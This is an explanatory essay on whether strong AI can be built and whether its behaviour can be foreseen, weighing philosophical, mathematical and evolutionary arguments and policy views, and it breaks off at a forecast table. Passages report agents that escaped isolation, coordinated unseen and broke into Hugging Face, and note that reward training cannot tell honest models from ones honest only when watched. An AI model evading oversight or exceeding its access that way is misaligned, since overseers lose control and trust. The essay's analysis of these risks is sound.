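# Whether strong AI is possible and whether its behaviour can be known in advance

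## The dispute and its terms

Strong AI is a machine that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental work, whether or not it is conscious. People have long asked whether anyone can build one and how it would behave, and these questions reached the general press in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". The magazine Prospect contrasted their views with those of Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks that rules written around a "future fantasy" distract governments from existing technology.

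Much of the dispute comes from undefined terms. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk both announced that the singularity had arrived. The term refers roughly to the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI as it improves itself. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant.

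Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual current name for strong AI at about human level, but its definitions differ. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, define it as a machine that matches or surpasses human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and disclaim any greater precision. Prospect magazine says it is typically defined more strictly, as the ability to do *any* cognitive task at least as well as the average person. A machine could meet the first standard years before it met the second. The magazine also objects that believers in AGI leave out empathy and emotional intelligence and keep the abilities that a test can grade, which makes the concept arbitrary and "scientifically meaningless". This objection has some force as a point about science, but a machine that did all the work a test can grade, with no empathy,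 would still severely disrupt most offices.

A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The journalist Jesse Singal concedes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the word has no precise definition.

### Doing the work and having a mind

The philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" another meaning, which still causes confusion. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he used the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. He did not dispute what he called "weak AI", the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

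Searle's argument against strong AI, in his sense of the term, is the Chinese room. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for matching one string of shapes with another. People outside hand in questions. He follows the rules and hands back other shapes, and the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Some of his critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only a part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still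 would not understand Chinese.

Philosophers still disagree about who was right. Searle grants at the start that the room's answers are as good as a person's, and this concession matters most for the question of what machines can do. He denies only that the room has a mind. He accepts that a machine could think, because he considers brains to be machines and holds that another machine with the same causal powers could think too.

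Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define the terms differently. In the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* of an older edition of their AI textbook, the "weak AI hypothesis" is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the "strong AI hypothesis" is that such machines would really be thinking. A machine that did all of humanity's mental work but had no inner life would confirm only the weak hypothesis. They think engineers can ignore the difference, just as shipbuilders can ignore the fact that Russian speakers say ships "swim" and English speakers don't. The comparison works for questions about what a machine can do, but it would be a poor guide to whether a machine can suffer, because that question is about the machine's inner life.

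### How a model is made

Many people picture a program as a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Searle's example, Roger Schank's story-reader at Yale, came close to that picture. It held a representation of what people know about restaurants, so it could answer that a man who stormed out over a burned hamburger had not eaten it. Anyone puzzled by the answer could look up the restaurant knowledge behind it. Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the best-known philosophical critic of AI, argued that no set of rules could capture human skill. Russell and Norvig reply that his argument counts against one way of programming computers but not against learning systems.

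Today's models learn. A model is a trained neural network, and making one takes roughly four steps.

1. Engineers write the code for the network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. These start out random. Text goes in as numbers, and out comes a probability for every word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most language models use a design that eight Google researchers published in 2017, the paper from which Singal dates the field's acceleration.
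2. They collect training data: web pages, books, computer code and much else.
3. A training program feeds the network a passage and checks its prediction against the word that really follows. If the network gave that word probability $p$, its error is $-\ln p$, which comes to about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01 and about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5. Calculus then shows, for each weight $w$, which way a small change would lower the error $L$, and the program moves the weight a little in that direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody writes in any grammar or chemistry. The network picks up whatever helps it predict.
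4. Further training by reward follows. The network now writes whole answers or carries out tasks, and a person, another model or an automatic check (does the program it wrote pass its tests?) gives each attempt a score. The training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring conduct becomes more likely.

The code that people wrote is therefore mostly a recipe for learning, and it could be nearly identical for a model that turns out helpful and one that turns out malicious. The behaviour comes from the weights. The makers can print out every weight and run the model on any input they choose, but the weights aren't labelled by function, and a single habit may depend on millions of them at once. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, have so far explained only parts of it. For the rest, the makers put the model in a situation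 and watch what it does, and they can't test every situation.

Reward training adds its own difficulty, because the score usually depends on what the model did rather than why. Suppose one model is honest, and another is honest only when it expects somebody to check. If somebody checks every training task, both models earn the same reward.

OpenAI faced this problem in practice in July 2026. A swarm of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) was supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents found ways to communicate and coordinate that, according to Singal, the company had never anticipated, and they broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, see the episode as a gross failure of security governance, not as emerging superintelligence.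 They may well be right, but even if better security had stopped the agents, OpenAI would still not have foreseen what they would try.

### Four questions

People who argue about strong AI tend to run four questions together:

- Can anyone build it?
- What would power it: larger versions of present models, or some method that nobody has invented yet?
- How would it behave?
- What may policy rest on: a forecast, a rough probability, measurements of present systems, or only harms that have already happened?

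An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published the first claim that the singularity was inevitable. But he held that the process that would bring it about "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important", in words that Fisher and Severini quote.

One can also be sure that strong AI is possible and still call its behaviour unknowable. Suppose engineers take a trained network that can write malicious software and give two copies of it different reward training. One is rewarded for refusing such work and the other for finishing any task it is given. Both can still write the software, so an observer who knew only what the network can do could not tell which copy would refuse. Anyone who expects strong AI from some future design is in that observer's position, or a worse one, since nobody has yet chosen the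 training. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence is likely, but by Fisher and Severini's account he held in 2009 that even detailed knowledge of current AI would not support any *certain* statement about future AGI. He nevertheless published a book in 2014, *Superintelligence*, on how such a machine might emerge and behave.

Not knowing how strong AI would behave does not settle what policy to adopt. Stilgoe wants governments to focus on the systems that exist. Others estimate the probability of outcomes they cannot foresee. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. The two had been exchanging open letters since September, including Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven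 Pinker On AI*, largely about whether intelligence is the kind of thing that keeps increasing. People insure their houses without knowing whether they will burn, but insurers can use records of past fires, and no such records exist for strong AI.

There are three views on these questions. The first is that nobody can build strong AI. The second is that it may be possible, but is too speculative to guide policy. The third is that the measured abilities of AI have risen so steadily that concern is justified even without a theory of intelligence.

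### Fisher and Severini's map of the camps

Fisher and Severini divide the disputants into "transformationalists," who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics," who doubt it will. They set aside whether the change would be good or bad. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, which differ in how much they claim to know about the future. "Strong" in this sense is unrelated to "strong AI."

Strong transformationalists hold that the transformation is inevitable. They include Vinge, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the fullest case. He grants that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that each is replaced by one that grows faster, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially and reaches a singularity in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists such as Bostrom say only that the transformation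 is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the projected curve. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted S-curves to many things, thinks that everything under competitive pressure runs into limits. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher of AI Margaret Boden, either reject long-range forecasts of technology or see no reason to give them priority. Fisher and Severini place the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years, near Boden. They also count Searle among the strong skeptics, on the grounds that he thinks intelligence can arise only from biological evolution. That is a stronger claim than he made in his 1980 argument, which allowed for a thinking machine with the brain's causal powers.

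On Fisher and Severini's reading, the camps differ mostly in their view of history and only to a small degree on technical facts. The best evidence for this is the disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, yet from largely the same record Kurzweil saw an exponential and Modis saw part of an S-curve. An S-curve with ceiling $C$ and midpoint $t_0$ has the form $C/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$, and long before the midpoint this is almost exactly $C\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$, a plain exponential. Early data fit both curves about equally well, so each man relies on his general beliefs about growth.

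Fisher and Severini suspect that even the cautious wing has inherited such beliefs. Bostrom took his dates for human-level machines from surveys of experts. Only 31 per cent of those asked replied to the later survey, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. This is a fair reason to distrust the dates, but it does not show what the respondents believed about history.

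Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the answers to the underlying questions are "not liable to scientific proof", as their own case against Modis shows. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and rising. Whatever Modis believed about natural limits, his forecast could be checked, and it was wrong. They also ask too much of believers in AGI by requiring an argument that technology will keep growing exponentially. Human ability is more or less fixed, so a straight line that keeps rising will reach it, and so will an S-curve whose ceiling lies above it. The shape of the growth determines when this happens and how abruptly.

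The strong skeptics split between two of the three views. Those who think only biology yields intelligence are close to the view that nobody can build strong AI, while Boden and Acemoglu are close to the view that the prospect is too speculative to guide policy. Bostrom's weak transformationalism is closest to the view that rising abilities justify concern, because it needs only a serious probability. Kurzweil and the other strong transformationalists also trust the rising curves, but they add a claim of inevitability that this view doesn't require. Modis fits none of the three neatly, because he trusts curves as much as Kurzweil does but expects them to flatten.

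## The view that strong AI cannot be built

Many critics think present methods will not produce strong AI. Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI, and that the danger lies in the limits, uses and weak regulation of existing systems. One could accept all of this and still expect a better design to succeed. A few writers go further and claim that no design, or no design that learns from data, will ever succeed.

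The fullest recent case for this view comes from Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. They published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022, with a second edition in 2025, and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Their argument concerns what mathematics can model. They are strict materialists, so they don't appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics.

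### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critical review by a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, lists the premises of the book. Combined with the 2026 paper, they give this argument:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system: the human body and brain in their natural and social surroundings.
2. The only way to build a machine with that intelligence is to copy the system in software, and this requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
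3. Complex systems are non-ergodic. Nobody can write down adequate equations for them, and no machine can learn an adequate model from samples, because learning from samples requires a distribution that stays the same.
4. So nobody can obtain the model, and nobody can build the machine.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. A complex system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts affect one another, and it behaves differently in different contexts. It also evolves, so the set of states it could be in changes over time.

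Ergodicity is a property of averages. A process $X(t)$ is ergodic if following one instance of it for long enough gives the same average as surveying very many instances at once:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

The left side is the average over time for one instance, and the right side is the average over all instances. The two are equal when the system has no separate regions in which an instance could get stuck. (Formally, any set of states that the system never enters or leaves must have probability 0 or 1.) Landgrebe and Smith's example is a bottle of water at rest. Over time each molecule moves through the whole bottle, so the history of one molecule gives the same averages as a snapshot of them all. They say this stops being true if somebody heats or shakes the bottle.

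They borrow a clearer example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies his wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average growth factor is $\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$, a gain of 5 per cent a round. But over many tosses he gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each leaves him with $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ of what he had. His typical growth factor is therefore $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$ a round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

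Both figures are correct. Suppose that many gamblers start with £100 each. After two rounds, a quarter of them have £225, half have £90 and a quarter have £36. The average is £110.25, yet three in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average is about £13,000, but the middle gambler has about 50 pence. The average is so high because a few gamblers win enormous sums. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how any one gambler was likely to do.

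The link to AI runs through the way models learn. A training program lowers the average error $\ell$ of a model $f$ on the $n$ examples it has:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

A model's makers want a low expected error on new cases, $R(f)=E_{\mathcal D}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. Standard learning theory treats the error on the training examples as a guide to this expected error, assuming that new cases come from the same distribution $\mathcal D$ as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life has no such distribution. During a conversation, for instance, new contexts arise and the speakers' intentions shift. A model may therefore score well in training and in every test and still fail afterwards.

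### Does non-ergodicity prevent learning?

The concern about changing conditions is real, and engineers call the problem distribution shift. But non-ergodicity alone does not show that strong AI is impossible.

Peters's gamble is easy to learn. From a record of 10,000 rounds, a program would soon find the two multipliers and that each occurs about half the time. It could then calculate both the average gain and the typical loss. The program needs only the rule that changes the gambler's wealth, and that rule stays the same even though the wealth never stabilises. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity isn't the obstacle. They would have to show that human behaviour lacks stable underlying rules, and much of it follows such rules, including those of English grammar, which change slowly, and those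 of arithmetic, which don't change.

They also conclude too quickly that a system must fail because its success isn't guaranteed. Low error in training does not guarantee low error later if the future differs from the examples. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor who qualified in 1990 will cope with the diseases of 2030 either, but most doctors manage because much of what they learned still applies.

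Another reason the book gives, which Rapaport quotes, is that any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of many long forecasts. A small error in today's weather data ruins a forecast for next month. But people act without such forecasts. A driver can't say where every car will be in ten minutes, so she keeps watching the road and correcting her steering. A machine that could keep looking would also need to be only roughly right about the next few seconds.

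### The simulation argument

The best-known argument that strong AI is possible in principle starts from physics. Landgrebe and Smith set it out in three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes from moment to moment.
3. A suitable computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes.

So a suitable computer could simulate a brain, and nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing whatever a brain does. The third step is a version of a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. He had quantum computers in mind, because ordinary ones could not meet his strict standard for quantum systems.

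Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. That is correct, so the argument isn't a proof. The principle is still a reasonable assumption, since physicists have simulated a great many systems and have no clear case of one that no computer could simulate.

Their second answer is the most important. Even if the principle is true, a simulation needs the equations for the particular brain and its exact starting state. By their count, that means describing the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this information or any way to measure it. They claim only that nobody can come to know the brain's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable if known.

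This is a strong objection to copying a particular person atom by atom. It is weaker against simulating *a* working brain, because brains do not depend on their exact microscopic state. Their molecules move at random and the body keeps replacing them, yet people can still think. Landgrebe and Smith reply that thought depends on the whole system, since drugs that disturb only part of it can badly disrupt thinking. This shows that some details matter, but not that every particle does. Nobody yet knows how much detail a simulation could leave out and still think.

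The third answer is that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a person's working life is also only one history. An accountant can do the accounts without being able to forecast the economy, and a perfect simulation of the accountant could do them too.

By the end of the paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, and say that they assert the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. Their abstract still describes AGI as "mathematically impossible". Rapaport had already raised the same problem with their book. He distinguishes the claim that there are no *known* mathematical methods for modelling complex systems from the claim that there *cannot be* any. The book asserts the second claim but supports it with evidence for the first.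 Its example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, where Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. To rule out new mathematics, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus.

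### Matching people without modelling a brain

These points matter only if engineers have to copy the brain, as the second premise requires. Rapaport thinks they don't. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means getting the same outputs by any method, from emulating it, which means going through the same inner steps. Two sorting programs, for example, can put a list in the same order by different steps. He says most AI researchers want the outputs. Strong AI only has to do the work, so the outputs are enough.

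Rapaport also objects to the standard that Landgrebe and Smith set. They say that self-driving cars would need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Landgrebe and Smith also criticize machines for missing puns and say that a machine might answer a cry for help with a routine question, but people miss puns too, and some freeze in emergencies. People get by with a partial picture of the world, and Rapaport argues that any thinker must, because one that attended to everything would never act.

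Landgrebe and Smith's best response is that partial models work only for a while, since the world keeps producing situations that the models left out. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation. If human work depends heavily on that ability, a collection of partial models might never be enough. This is a serious reason to doubt that learning systems will cope with novelty. Rapaport partly shares the doubt. In 2023 he thought statistical learning alone would fall short and engineers would have to combine it with other methods. But the doubt is about how well machines will perform, which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't settle.

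### Can a machine learn human behaviour from examples?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a theorem, which Landgrebe and Smith do not. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they agree that a thinking machine is possible in principle. But they claim that learning to behave like a human from examples is intractable, meaning that the number of steps grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish a large one. For a problem of size $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$.

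They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal D$ of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ binary digits, with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that behaves in a roughly human way. The standard for "roughly" is very low. If $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ contains those that would be human-like in situation $s$, she must find, with some non-negligible probability, a program for which

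$$\Pr\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random guess. The extra term $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. So the program only has to beat guessing by a small margin. Dr Ingenia's data contain no errors, she may use any present or future learning method, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

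The proof works by showing that a fast method for her task would also solve a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In the puzzle, somebody hands over binary strings, each with the label 0 or 1, and makes a promise. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. The proof then goes as follows:

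1. Suppose that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as situations and their labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. Either way the method has solved the puzzle quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, so there is no such method.

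(Like most results of this kind, it assumes that certain famous problems have no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe and nobody has proved.)

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the error is in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, but the puzzle's strings can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a code designed to look random. A method might learn human behaviour very well and fail on such a code, in which case step 2 does not apply to it. The proof therefore needs a method that works on *every* distribution. Computer scientists have known for decades that no such method exists, because some functions are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because the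 general class of such puzzles is.

He supports this by pointing out that nothing in the mathematics describes people, so the proof works the same way if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label ImageNet, which neural networks learned to do years ago. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

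Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar. Any real learning method also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. Children may be the best example, because they learn to behave like people largely by watching and listening to other people, which would be very hard to explain if the task were intractable for every learner.

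Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable. He thinks a repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to deal with inductive bias. One possible repair is to look for some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a secret code. Such behaviour might exist, since people can work through complicated procedures with pen and paper. But the task gets easier if the data include their working. Without it, a failure to learn isn't very interesting, because nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key that the data omit, and this has little to do with intelligence.

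Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument against the claim that AGI is *inevitable*. They argue that we could know a search will succeed only if we had a practical procedure that provably finds what we are looking for, and nobody has one for AGI. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability.

Mathematics is a useful comparison. Finding proofs is provably hard in general, but *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that this result concerns an infinite set of cases, and that computers have found particular proofs for decades. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had been open for about sixty years.

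### Gödel and the Chinese room

Two older arguments come up in almost every discussion of the subject. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any such system $F$ that never contradicts itself and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, he showed how to write a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this sentence". If $F$ proved $G$, it would contradict itself. So $F$ never proves $G$, and this makes $G$ true.

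The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose from 1989, that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows human minds can do something machines can't. In their argument, a computer that proves theorems works as a formal system, so there is a true sentence it can't prove, but a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.

If this argument were sound, it would limit the machine's behaviour, because people could establish some piece of mathematics that the machine could not. But Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can usually prove this itself. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. She may know this about a simple system, but nobody could check it for a program as intricate as a human mind. People also hold contradictory beliefs and make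 mistakes, and Gödel's theorem sets no such limit on a machine that sometimes gets things wrong. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), both Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were wary of claims of this kind that assume humans are infallible.

Searle's Chinese room limits only understanding, since he grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

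### What evolution shows

Another argument that strong AI is possible comes from evolution. Mutation and natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or equations for the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that if an unplanned process could do this, human engineers, who can plan ahead and copy what works, should be able to do it too.

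Evolution produced human intelligence without a predictive model of it, which counts against the premise that building intelligence requires one. The people who train neural networks don't have such a model either. They set a score and let the training program adjust the weights. The comparison with evolution has limits, since evolution worked with living cells over hundreds of millions of years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that re-running the evolution of nervous systems on a computer within a year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second, far beyond any existing machine. Engineers would have to find a method that needs far less computation.

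The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may be very weak evidence of how hard it is to produce. In a big enough universe, intelligence would evolve somewhere whether it arose on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion. In either case, only planets where it had evolved would have anyone to wonder about it, so human beings were bound to find it in their own past.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They found that how serious it is depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. Both suppositions then predict what people see, so the fact that humans evolved can't decide between them. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random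 pick from all *possible* observers. This favours theories on which there are more observers, so your existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and the difficulty disappears. However, the same reasoning also lets you be almost sure, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is crowded.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that even on the self-sampling assumption, there is some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly clever, largely independently. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Anyone asking how hard intelligence is to evolve must belong to a species that evolved it, but that species could have existed without clever octopuses. The existence of clever octopuses therefore suggests that getting from a simple nervous system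 to a fairly clever animal isn't extraordinarily hard. It is weaker evidence about the origin of life or the step from clever animals to people. The difficulty of originating life matters little to engineers, because they don't have to invent the cell, but they do have to get from the intelligence of a clever animal to that of a person.

The timing of evolution on Earth also gives evidence about how many improbable steps intelligence required. The physicist Brandon Carter supposed that evolution must pass through $n$ very improbable steps during the time $T$ for which a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where it succeeds, the steps tend to be evenly spread, and the average time left at the end is $T/(n+1)$. With hundreds of such steps, intelligence would usually appear just before its planet became uninhabitable. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left out of five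 or six billion, which fits a handful of hard steps much better than hundreds, though any one of those steps could still have been extremely unlikely.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection from luck can be wholly or moderately defused, depending on which rule is correct. In any case, the objection applies only to the inference that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if people are the only intelligent beings in the universe, they still show that matter can produce intelligence. Someone who thinks a computer never could must say what brains do that computers can't reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains cope with non-ergodic surroundings, but they don't identify any physical process in the brain that a computer could not carry out.

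### What the arguments would already rule out

An impossibility argument is doubtful if it also rules out things that machines do every day, and the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is the clearest case. In next-word prediction, the situation is a passage of human writing and the behaviour is the next word. If a model chooses from 50,000 words and 50 of them would be natural at that point, a random guess is right once in a thousand tries. Language models do vastly better than that. A page of text is about 24,000 binary digits long, and models regularly continue such pages sensibly, so their success isn't covered by the exception that van Rooij and colleagues allow for trivially simple situations, where $n$ is small. Van Rooij and colleagues also expect strict tests to show that existing systems behave quite unlike people. Such tests may well find large differences, but the theorem implies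 that, by its own standard, the systems should do hardly better than chance.

Landgrebe and Smith's statements have a similar problem when taken literally. In the first edition of their book, published a few months before ChatGPT, they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. In 2023 Rapaport conceded that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, though he doesn't think it understands anything. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are words or pieces of words. Almost any original paragraph that a user types into a chatbot is such a sequence. In the same paper, they criticize the benchmarks but concede that models show some measurable ability on tests designed to keep the answers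 out of their training data. They also call language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering when somebody carefully reviews the output.

A more modest version of their claim is that no machine will stay reliable, as people do, while its surroundings keep changing in ways nobody prepared it for. Ordinary chatbot use doesn't refute this, because a model can write a good reply to a new paragraph and still be unable to run a business for ten years.

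Nothing that models do conflicts with the Gödel argument or Searle's Chinese room argument. A program can prove any number of theorems without proving its own Gödel sentence, and Searle's argument is compatible with any level of performance.

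## The view that strong AI is too speculative to guide policy

People who hold this view argue that too little is known about strong AI to justify costly rules. Nobody has shown that strong AI is impossible, but many things are possible that no government plans for.

*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, responds to the warnings that Anthropic employees gave in September 2026. "We have no idea how to create such machines," Newport wrote of superintelligent AI, adding that nobody knows whether they are possible and that, if they are, the companies still lack many key innovations. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that he would put extinction by AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". Unlike nuclear or biological war, he says, it is a made-up risk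 that people have learned from films.

Newport and Kaplan both favour some control over AI companies, and object only to policy that starts from the risk of human extinction. Newport thinks the experiments behind the break-in at Hugging Face were reckless, and he wants somebody to intervene against the labs. Kaplan compares AI systems to toys that a child might choke on, which need testing and controls.

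Newport's ignorance argument is a good reason to distrust anyone's date for superintelligence, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is far off. His claim that many innovations are missing is a forecast about research nobody has done. That forecast could be wrong, since engineers trained networks to hold a conversation without a theory of conversation.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), by two computer scientists at Princeton, is the most careful statement of this view. It imagines the pair predicting an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, and the paper argues that they should ask the same of anyone who puts a number on extinction by AI. The comparison is a good objection to probabilities given without evidence. It is a weaker objection to concern about AI in general,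 because nobody is trying to bring aliens here, while several companies are trying to build superintelligence and outsiders can test the systems they have made so far.

### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people on the basis of forecasts of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They do not object to academics making such forecasts or to companies using them privately. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record.

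An insurer prices a driver's policy using past accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. The choice of class is always partly subjective, but for car accidents it might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. The choice matters more for political events. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had done so before, and they could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, the proposed reference classes include extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

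A theory can supply a probability without any past cases. If a poker player needs one more heart, and nine of the 47 cards she can't see are hearts, her chance of getting one on the next card is 9/47, or about 19 per cent, even if nobody has ever played the game before.

Scientists estimate the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact by combining the two methods, in steps that a sceptic can check. Nobody has recorded such an impact, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, then extend that relation to larger, rarer impacts. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

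Nobody can make a calculation like the asteroid one for an AI catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might count as a small loss of control, but no known law relates small losses of control to large ones, and the systems change with every release. Some researchers instead estimate how many computations the human brain performs and assume that strong AI would need about as many. Both steps are much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and even if they were sound, they would not show whether people could control the result.

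That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who specialise in prediction and train themselves to avoid common biases, spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

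| Group | Low (25th percentile) | Median | High (75th percentile) |
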